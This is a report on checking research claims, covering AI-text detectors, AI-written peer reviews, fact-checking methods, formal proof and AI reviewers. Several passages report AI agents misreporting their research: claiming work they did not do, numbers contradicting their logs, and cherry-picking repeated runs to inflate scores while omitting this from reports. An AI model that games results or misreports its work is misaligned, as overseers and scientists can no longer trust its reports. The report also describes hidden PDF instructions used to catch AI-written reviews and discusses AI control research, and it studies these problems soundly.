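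The abstract of one arXiv paper claims that a theorem-proving method succeeded 100.0% of the time on one test and outperformed its rivals. The caption of the table with those numbers states that they are a planning scenario and not measured results, but a reader who saw only the abstract would have no reason to doubt them.

Unlike most invented citations, these notes bear on the findings themselves. A number that the authors describe as simulated is not evidence for their method. Several of the ICLR submissions, though, have blanks or "TBD" where results should be, which leaves the work incomplete but doesn't mislead anyone. Shah points out that the notes don't establish whether the authors ran the experiments, used AI or meant to deceive. An author might have measured the real values, put them in the table and forgotten to delete the note.

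The arXiv papers had passed moderation, so moderators had either missed the notes or not considered them a reason to reject the papers. The ICLR papers were new submissions, so they can't show what peer reviewers would have missed. Shah has told the conference's organisers about these submissions.

Shah doesn't estimate how common such papers are. He found more possible cases on arXiv than he had time to verify, and his search could find only manuscripts that still contained the note. If an author deletes the note but keeps the made-up numbers, the table looks normal, and a reviewer would need the underlying data or a repeat of the experiment to detect them.

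## Does it help to know that AI wrote the text?

Editors who can't check every claim look for signs of trouble that are easier to check, and one possible sign is that AI wrote the manuscript. Software can now identify entirely AI-written text fairly reliably. This is a much less reliable way to find errors, because many AI-written manuscripts are sound and many human-written ones contain errors.

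### How authorship detectors work

Most commercial detectors are classifiers trained on many texts by people and by models to tell the two apart. Pangram, a commercial detector that many researchers use, splits a document into segments and scores each one before labeling the whole, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

Other detectors use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, because models tend to write more predictably than people do, as Park, Jeong and Kim explain in *Style as a Confound* (2026). They can mistake a person's text for a model's when the person writes predictably, as people often do in a second language.

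Word frequencies can be used to estimate how much of a collection a model wrote, but not which texts. Suppose 1% of human abstracts contain the word "testament", and 5% of a model's abstracts do. If 2% of the abstracts in a journal contain it, the model probably wrote about a quarter of them, since 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. Real estimates combine many words. In *More A than I*, Keener looked for sudden rises in ChatGPT's favourite words in political science articles. These estimates fail if people start using the same words themselves.

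A third approach is to put hidden marks in the text. A developer can make a model favour certain words in a pattern that software can later recognise, but this requires the developer's cooperation. A conference can instead hide instructions in the papers it sends to reviewers, so that a model asked to write a review leaves a trace in the review.

### How often are detectors wrong?

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the AI detectors Pangram and GPTZero, starting with 306 published abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which people had certainly written. They then had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract and, separately, write a new one from the article.

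| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstract with AI-improved prose | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| New abstract that AI wrote from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

Neither detector wrongly flagged any of the originals, although with 306 texts the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. The middle row is more troubling for anyone using a detector to judge research, because a model had reworded these abstracts but the research was still the authors' own. The model was told to do more than correct grammar, so lighter editing might be flagged less often.

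Karr and colleagues also tested 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them and GPTZero 8.9%, but nobody knows how many of the authors had used AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts and 2.1% of chemistry abstracts. Theologians may use AI more, or the detector may react to their vocabulary, since texts with more long and academic words tended to get higher scores. Commercial rewriting software can hide AI text from detectors, though its success varies widely between studies.

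Other independent tests also found few false alarms on purely human text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports none from either detector on 200 human texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. But false alarms were much more common when the researchers also counted the label "mixed", which the detectors give to texts that seem partly AI-written. The detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers* compared them on a sample of 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. GPTZero gave a different verdict on 118 articles, and in 108 of these only Pangram flagged AI use.

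Earlier detectors did badly on text by people writing in a second language. In a 2023 study of seven detectors, one flagged nearly 98% of English exam essays by Chinese students as AI-written, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the detection company Turnitin responded that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words.

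Park, Jeong and Kim studied 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers, along with versions that professional editors had corrected. They ran 13 freely available detectors at their standard settings. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false alarm rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for Log-rank. Human editing lowered one detector's false alarm rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%. The study had no native speakers for comparison and did not include Pangram or GPTZero, so it can't show whether the best commercial detectors wrongly flag second-language authors more often than native speakers.

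An editor might also ask a chatbot whether AI wrote a text. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 language models judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI-written ones, most of them a few paragraphs long. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99.2% of the time on average, while an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance.

### Can people tell without software?

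In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of short news pieces, on a scale from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human). They gave AI and human texts similar ratings, and the average for each of the six AI models was between 44 and 55.

The comparison with human text is weak because about 98% of the pieces were AI-written. If participants saw all the pieces equally often, they made only about 46 judgments of human writing. The ratings of AI text are better evidence that most people didn't recognise it, but a minority may usually be right even if the average doesn't show it.

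Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a minority of people who can usually tell AI text from human text. They collected 300 non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by models such as GPT-4o and o1-pro. In the first batch of 60, four people who didn't use language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles, but they also labelled about half of the human articles as AI. Five people who often used models for writing caught 92.7% and rarely mislabelled a human article. These five then judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong only once.

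People without relevant experience did about as well as chance in both studies, so the two are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. The vote among the five frequent users also matters, because one of them caught only 16.7% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those that o1-pro had written to sound more human. Both studies used models that are now old, and experienced readers may need to learn new clues as models change.

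To spot AI text, the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study looked for formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and overused words such as "crucial". A false article and an accurate one can both have all of these features.

### From an AI-written text to a wrong one

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 200. Its detector flags 90% of the AI-written manuscripts and 1% of the human ones. It therefore flags 180 AI-written manuscripts and 8 human ones, so a flagged manuscript has a 96% chance of being AI-written (180 ÷ 188). That chance is lower when AI writing is rarer. If AI had written only 20 of the 1,000, the same detector would flag 18 AI-written manuscripts and about 10 human ones, and the chance would fall to 65%.

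The editor also needs to know how often each kind of manuscript is wrong. Suppose that 30% of AI-written manuscripts and 20% of human ones contain a serious error. With 200 AI-written manuscripts, the chance that a flagged one contains a serious error is then:

0.957 × 30% + 0.043 × 20% = 29.6%

About 56 of the 188 flagged manuscripts would contain a serious error, out of 220 faulty manuscripts in the whole pile. The detector is very good at detecting AI authorship, but when used to find errors it has a precision of 30% and a recall of 25%. An editor who picked 188 manuscripts at random would find about 41 faulty ones, so the detector adds only about 14.

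Improving the detector hardly helps. The next table assumes a perfect detector, which flags all 200 AI-written manuscripts and no others. Each human-written manuscript still has a 20% chance of containing a serious error.

| AI-written manuscripts with a serious error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 27% |
| 60% | 60% | 43% |

If AI-written manuscripts were wrong less often than human-written ones, as in the first row, the detector would flag the sounder papers. Even when AI-written manuscripts are wrong three times as often, most of the faulty manuscripts are written by humans and go unflagged. A correct flag also doesn't show which claim is wrong, so the editor still has to do all the checking.

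Figures for the second step are scarce, but AI-written papers seem to be weaker on average. According to Cal Newport's *Easy is Overrated*, the management journal Organization Science rejected before review nearly 70% of manuscripts with heavy AI use and 44% of those without AI. It accepted 3.2% of papers with heavy AI use and 12% of those with little. The editors did not know how much AI the writers had used. But editors also reject papers for being dull or badly written, so these figures don't measure errors. The higher rate of invented citations in fields with more AI-assisted writing is more direct evidence, though it concerns only one kind of error.

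### What detection has revealed about peer reviews

Reviewers use AI too. Pangram (2025), which sells an AI-text detector, ran it on the reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference and estimated that AI had written 15,899 of them, or 21%, in full. More than half showed some AI involvement. As a control, Pangram tested the conference's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and the detector labelled none of them fully AI-written. This control doesn't measure how often the detector gives that label to reviews that a person drafted and a model rewrote.

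ICLR's own account gives no percentage. The organisers ran two detectors on all the reviews. They then told area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. Area chairs were to treat a flag as one possible sign of a poor review. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI to help with the writing but made reasonable judgments.

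Pangram also found that reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores. It concludes that reviewers were leaving the judgment to AI as well as the writing. That is plausible, but reviewers who take less care may give higher scores for other reasons.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of the same 8,015 ICLR papers. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores favoured the accepted one about 82% of the time and the AI scores about 71%. Human reviewers may have judged the papers better, or area chairs may have given less weight to reviews the detectors had flagged. The chairs knew which reviews were flagged and saw the scores before deciding. Discounting the flagged reviews would make the human scores match the decisions better even if both kinds of review were equally good.

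The machine learning conference ICML used hidden text to detect AI-written reviews, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers let some reviewers use AI for limited purposes and banned others from using it, though nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to accept the ban. They then hid instructions in each submitted PDF that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of choosing any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

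The organisers found AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use it. A person checked every case, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

ICML's 1% is not comparable with Pangram's 21%, because the hidden instructions mainly caught reviewers who gave a model the PDF and pasted in its answer, and word of the method spread early in the review period. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they did not judge the quality of the reviews. They punished reviewers for breaking an agreement, and the breach is a good reason to act even if every review was accurate.

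### Should editors judge a text by who wrote it?

Some reviewers refuse to read AI-written manuscripts. Hullman and Siddiq (2026), in *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, invite reviewers to decline a paper if AI seems to have written most of its prose. They argue that peer review depends on authors having chosen their claims and being ready to defend them, and that AI prose makes it less certain that they have and are. A commenter on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) suggests rejecting such papers without comments, so that the author can't feed them back into the model.

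Hullman and Siddiq's argument doesn't depend on AI text being wrong more often, and it is somewhat persuasive because reviewers take so much on trust. But a paper's prose is poor evidence of how involved its author was in the research. Scientists may let a model write the paper after running every experiment themselves, and someone who doesn't understand the research at all can rewrite a model's draft in their own words. Hullman and Siddiq don't want editors to reject papers just because they contain AI text.

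ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, but it used detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection. It acted only when a senior reviewer found concrete faults such as false claims or invented references. This fits the calculation above, in which a detector's flag is a weak reason to look more closely and a much weaker reason to reject.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require authors to state in detail what they used AI for. His own essay begins with such a statement, in which he reports that he wrote all the text himself but used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts and to help compile the bibliography. A statement like this can be more useful to a checker than a detector's score because it shows which parts of the work depended on a model.

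In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Turner (2026) argues against requiring them, although he requires them from his own students. He says that honest authors attract suspicion, dishonest ones leave the box blank, and the editor still has to check the evidence. In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, a guest editor describes how relying on disclosure can go wrong. The editor suspected that AI had written some reviews, but the chief editor said to treat them as genuine because the reviewers had not ticked the box for AI use.

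A third group would judge the work on its merits. Savulescu and Schuklenk, in *Forget Plagiarism*, argue that originality, usefulness and contribution are what matter now. *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the journal Philosophy & Public Affairs knowingly published an article written mostly by AI, in the hope of starting a debate. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *why reject the best?*, asks why a journal should reject an AI-written article that its best reviewers consider good enough. He would still require contributors to state their role, such as author, co-author, prompter or just the person who submitted the article.

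Singer limits his proposal to philosophy and related fields, where readers can assess most of an argument from the text alone. An experimental paper depends on data that reviewers usually take on trust. Asking for the data and code would address that problem more directly than asking who wrote the text.

Judging every manuscript on its merits also takes time. At Organization Science's acceptance rates, editors handle about 31 manuscripts with heavy AI use for each one they accept, compared with about eight with little AI use.

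## How can a single claim be verified, and what does each kind of check cost?

Whether an AI wrote a text is a poor guide to whether it contains errors, so someone eventually has to check the claims. Checks take anywhere from a few seconds of computer time to days of a specialist's work. They also test different things, so a claim can pass a quick check and fail a slower one.

### Asking a model to spot the errors

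The quickest method is to give a language model the text and ask which words are wrong. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, tested this at the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei, starting from 234 corrections it had printed between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 concerned a wrong word (such as "Washington State" for "Oregon State"), 79 a wrong number and 30 a whole phrase. They then planted similar errors in other articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words without looking anything up.

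When the model marked a word as an error, it was right 78.7% of the time (precision), but it found only 38.8% of the errors (recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two, fell from 52% to 17% on 147 real mistakes taken from the corrections.

The model was best at finding errors that the surrounding text contradicted. It was also fairly good at finding wrong units and misplaced digits, which often produce absurd figures, such as a world-record body weight of 635 grams. But one of Nikkei's corrections changed a company's capital from 30 million yen to 35 million. Both figures are plausible, so a reader would need a source to find that error.

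People and models also seem to make different mistakes. Wrong units, misplaced digits and mix-ups between Japanese characters that sound alike made up 49 of the 234 corrections. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one such error among 620 hallucinations from two older collections. The comparison is rough, because the hallucinations were answers to questions, not news articles. Still, a checker that works well on human text may do badly on model text, or the reverse.

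### Comparing each claim with a source

Most automated fact-checkers split a text into small claims, compare each one with outside sources, and combine the verdicts into a score for the whole text, a procedure that *DecMetrics* (2025) describes.

Software that splits a text into claims can miss some of them. "The drug lowered blood pressure, so patients lived longer" contains two findings and a claim that one caused the other. If the software lists only the two findings, it may confirm both and never test the causal claim. The score also depends on how many claims the software divides the text into. A text with one false claim scores 80% if the software finds five claims in it and 90% if it finds ten.

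When the text cites sources, the checker can test whether each one supports the claim it is cited for. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pair of claim and source 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. If six of ten claims have full support, three have partial support and one has none, the average is 0.5 and the share with full support is 60%. An editor would still need to see the score for each claim, because the unsupported one may be the text's main finding.

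A source can also support a claim but itself be wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that cited work may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that many claims in a research report have no citation because the writer combined several documents. Their checking program, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report and searches beyond its reference list. It looks for specific details in each document it finds, and repeats the search until it has enough evidence or reaches its budget. On claims from AI-written research reports, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an older program that relies on short search extracts. The same team built both DeepFact-Eval and the test, so the test may have favoured their program.

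Checking claims one at a time becomes expensive when the model has to reread the source for each, since checking 60 claims against an 8,000-word source would mean reading 480,000 words. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a tool for checking statements in peer reviews that avoids this by dividing the work. A large model lists what each statement assumes, without seeing the reviewed paper, and only a cheaper model reads the paper to answer specific questions about it. *ElementCheck* (2026) reduces the cost by checking the factual elements within each sentence, so it relies less on splitting the text completely. Huang and colleagues also made a version of DeepFact-Eval that checks related claims together, and they report large savings with little loss of accuracy.

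### Measuring how much a model disagrees with itself

Checkers can sometimes expose a guess without any source, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns this kind of inconsistency into a number. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the procedure. A model answers the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then:

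semantic entropy = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over all groups)

For example, a checker might ask a model ten times which city hosted a clinical trial. Six answers mean Boston, three mean Chicago and one means Denver. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90.

| Ten answers to the same question | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All Boston | 0 |
| Six Boston, three Chicago, one Denver | 0.90 |
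| Ten different cities | 2.30 |

Grouping answers by meaning prevents differences in wording from looking like uncertainty. If three of the Boston answers were "Boston" and three were "Boston, Massachusetts", a program that compared only the words would count four groups and give a score of 1.31.

In the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time. The method needs perhaps ten answers instead of one, and the second model may have to compare up to 45 pairs of them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a statistical method that performs as well with 41% fewer answers on average. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that use less computation and estimate the uncertainty without repeated sampling.

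Comparing repeated answers still misses an error that the model makes every time. If the model answers "Boston" ten times, the score is 0 even if the trial took place in Baltimore. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama model gave the same wrong answer all ten times in about 12% of its hallucinations. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that larger models make such errors at least as often as smaller ones. All four kinds of detector it tested had clear weaknesses on these errors, though a method that also used a second model did better. As models guess less, a larger share of their remaining errors may be of this kind.

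### Comparing a paper with its code and records

Rerunning a paper's code can take as much computer time as the original work. Reading the code and the logs (the records programs write as they run) and comparing them with the paper takes less.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, did this for 135 papers written by AI agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out long tasks on their own. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions that each new paper had to meet. Nine agents then each wrote a paper on every follow-up. GPT-6 Astra judged each paper, along with its code and logs, against those conditions.

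None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the part on integrity. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge, did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing on integrity, but it may have favoured its own work. GPT-5.6 Sol had six papers pass, Claude Opus 5.5 had four, and the other six agents had none. A paper failed if it broke even one condition, so the 114 probably include careless mistakes as well as serious misreporting.

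The agents spent 1,943 hours writing the papers, or about 14 hours per paper. Judging them took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per paper. The checking was quick partly because the scientists had set the conditions in advance and the agents had to hand over their code and logs. A reviewer who receives only a PDF would need far longer to find the same faults, and could not find some of them.

Complete records can still mislead a checker who doesn't compare them with the plan. One agent, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four mathematical functions at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked whether the experiments were complete against the same faulty schedule. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started. Rerunning all the code would have given the same result.

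### Formal proof

Mathematical claims allow a much stronger check. In a proof assistant, people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians now often use, rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, so polished writing can't hide a gap.

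In 2008 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof in 2019. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson wrote that he had worked through the proof from start to finish, taking some standard facts on trust, and understood it reasonably well. He called it great. Paata Ivanishvili then found what appeared to be a fatal flaw in one of its lemmas, and Keller and Klein retracted it.

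In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the full Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof, but believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had gone through and understood it. Four of those experts, who had proved a special case that August, also wrote a shorter explanation for specialists.

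Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Aaronson and Ambainis's conjecture is about polynomials, in this case formulas that take a string of bits (0s and 1s) and always give a value between 0 and 1. A bit's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least *v*/*d* raised to a fixed power, where *v* is the variance of the polynomial's values and *d* is its degree, a measure of its complexity. The power must be the same for any number of bits.

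If someone translating this into Lean let the power depend on the number of bits, the statement would become easy to prove but would no longer settle the question about quantum computers. Lean would still accept a proof of it, because Lean checks a proof only against the statement it is given. Definitions need the same care. In 2019 Aaronson defined influence by averaging the size of the changes, while PSI averages their squares. The difference is harmless here, since a bound on one gives a bound on the other with a different power, but a computer can't check whether a definition is the intended one. Lean also lets authors assume statements without proving them, so anyone checking a proof should list its assumptions, which takes a single command.

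This division of work lets people rely on proofs that nobody could read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take 201 days to read at one line per second without a break. A person checking the proof needs to read only the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions.

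Lean's guarantee doesn't cover what people write about a theorem, so a correct proof can still come with a misleading abstract. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which he and others already expected not to exist.

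Formal proof used to take a great deal of work. Thomas Hales and his collaborators spent more than a decade on a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and finished in 2014. AI has reduced the time to days for some problems. But formal proof works only for claims that people can express mathematically. In a drug trial, for example, a proof assistant could check the statistics but not whether the patients took the drug.

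### Repeating the study or asking a specialist

The most direct check on an experimental finding is to repeat the experiment. Suppose half the claims in a field are true. A good repeat study detects a real effect 80% of the time, and when there is no effect, it still reports one in the original direction 2.5% of the time. A claim that passes then has a 97% chance of being true, and one that fails has a 17% chance. A single repeat is therefore very informative, but a failure doesn't prove the claim false. If both studies share a flaw, such as a badly calibrated instrument, a claim that passes has less than a 97% chance of being true.

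A specialist's opinion costs less than a new experiment, but it can be unreliable. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. Each specialist had proposed the research questions and chose the three of six reports they felt most confident about. The claims included hidden test items with known answers, and the specialists had to do well on these to receive full pay. They judged 60.8% of the test items correctly. Four fifths of the items contained errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%.

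The specialists were much more accurate when they judged arguments than when they checked claims from scratch. In each of four further rounds, an AI checker that disagreed with the existing verdict had to give its evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. The new procedure doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the specialists were looking at the same claims again and the AI checkers were getting better. But the result suggests that experts use their time more effectively when someone else has already collected the evidence.

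### Research projects carried out by AI agents

A whole research project combines all these problems. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data differ from what is expected. For each question, an agent had six days, up to $3,000 for model use and a further budget for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

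They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, run hundreds of experiments and supplied a script that reproduced their results, so a rerun of the code would have found little wrong. The faults were in the research. The agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the second paper, an agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

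The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the questions. But their objections were specific enough for others to check, and repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Each of the two main runs used about $1,300 to $1,500 of computing. Grading took experts days, which Kirgis and colleagues give as the reason they could study only two papers.

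Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the same model failed the integrity conditions on all 15 of its papers, and in nine of them it claimed work it had not done. The two studies counted different things, since Lee and colleagues included mismatches that may have been honest mistakes. Supervision may also explain some of the difference. In Kirgis and colleagues' projects, subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught each case.

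*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which misleading reports appeared. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

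Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If chance typically moves a score up or down by one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the average run. The models' working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only briefly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them.

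The reports also described the methods in detail without making clear that they were unhelpful, already known, or both. Owen and Bye note that the reports were not directly untrue. The main problem was what the models had left out, so a claim-by-claim check might have passed most of the sentences. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such a model's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using it.

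These results describe agents working alone on open-ended questions. AI can still speed up research when people choose the questions and check the answers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research.

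### Could AI get alignment research plausibly wrong?

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. Leading developers hope to hand much of it to AI, including research on how to control systems more capable than any today. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (John Wentworth, 2025) argues that this could end in disaster even without sabotage by the AI. Wentworth thinks the likelier danger is "slop", research that looks right to the developers but isn't. They could rely on it to build a far more powerful system and discover the mistake only when it is too late to fix.

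Most engineers can test a design before anyone depends on it, but a method for controlling a superhuman system might work on every weaker system and fail on the first dangerous one. Developers would then have to judge the method largely by the arguments for it, and training AI models on human approval may make their bad arguments more persuasive.

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, made the influential argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, so people could supervise AI researchers whose work they could not have done themselves. Lean is the best example, since it fully checked a proof that experts had failed to find for 18 years. Lee and colleagues also judged the papers in a small fraction of the time the agents needed to write them.

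Wentworth argues that people often can't evaluate what they don't understand. His example, in a 2022 essay, is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows indoor air outside and so draws hot air into the rest of the house. Customers rate these machines highly because they notice the cool air in front of them. The retracted 2019 proof shows that even experts in the subject can make this kind of mistake with access to the whole argument.

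In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith separates the risk that people can't evaluate an AI's research from the risk that the AI deliberately undermines it. He also distinguishes experiments on existing models, which researchers can check much as they check other science, from conceptual work about systems that don't yet exist. He expects the conceptual work to be much harder to evaluate. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of evaluating and supervising AI that does the rest.

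The tests of AI agents support Wentworth's premise that models can produce convincing reports of poor research. They are weaker evidence that developers would believe those reports, because the reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were not fooled and Epoch AI found the inflated scores. But those reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and Epoch AI had a published method for comparison and access to the models' working notes. Developers assessing a new theory of how to control a superhuman system might have the notes, but they would have no known answer to compare the theory with.

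## How many errors do AI reviewers find?

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a program built around one, that reads a whole manuscript and reports faults in it. In tests published in 2026, the best found about 64% to 81% of the errors that researchers had planted in real papers, often for less than a dollar per paper. The weakest found almost none. In older planted-error studies, human reviewers found roughly a quarter to a third of the serious errors. Those studies used different papers and errors, so the figures don't show how much better the AI reviewers are.

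### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer is a model given a paper and one instruction, such as "write a referee report". The model must cover everything in a single answer, so it may examine a few sections closely and skim the rest. Most purpose-built reviewers therefore divide up the reading.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAIReview, an open-source program from a University of Chicago lab, not OpenAI. It checks each passage against the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. If page 3 defines *N* as the number of patients and page 14 uses it for the number of visits, the summary can help the model detect the inconsistency. At the end, the program merges comments about the same problem. The reviewer presented in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) instead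 goes through the main text three times, first to write an outline, then to take detailed critical notes, and finally to write the review.

Other systems divide the work by type of fault. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for AAAI, a large AI conference. Separate stages examined each submission's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day.

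Running a model many times finds more errors but also produces more objections to read. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that raises ten objections per run and has a 10% chance of finding the one critical error. Ten independent runs would find it about 65% of the time, but someone would have to check about 100 objections. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) is designed to avoid this. One model splits the paper into segments and assigns more computing to the harder ones, and others examine each segment in depth. A final model merges their reports and uses web search to remove objections based on papers or theorems that don't exist.

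The order of the objections matters too, because a busy reader may stop after the first few. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors that each undermined a central claim, and asked five models to rank the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5, which did best, included the planted error in its top ten passages 39.1% of the time, but in its top three only 19.2% of the time. Good objections can also be lost when the findings of separate stages are merged into a final review. In a test of the AAAI system, the stage for significance caught 53% of the errors of that type, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

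### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors ranged from wrong statistics to unjustified causal claims. The first set was too easy to reveal differences between the models, so Litvak made harder errors. Some involved deleting important text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure.

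Litvak then gave the papers to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and to two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The table shows six of the eleven systems.

| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
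| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
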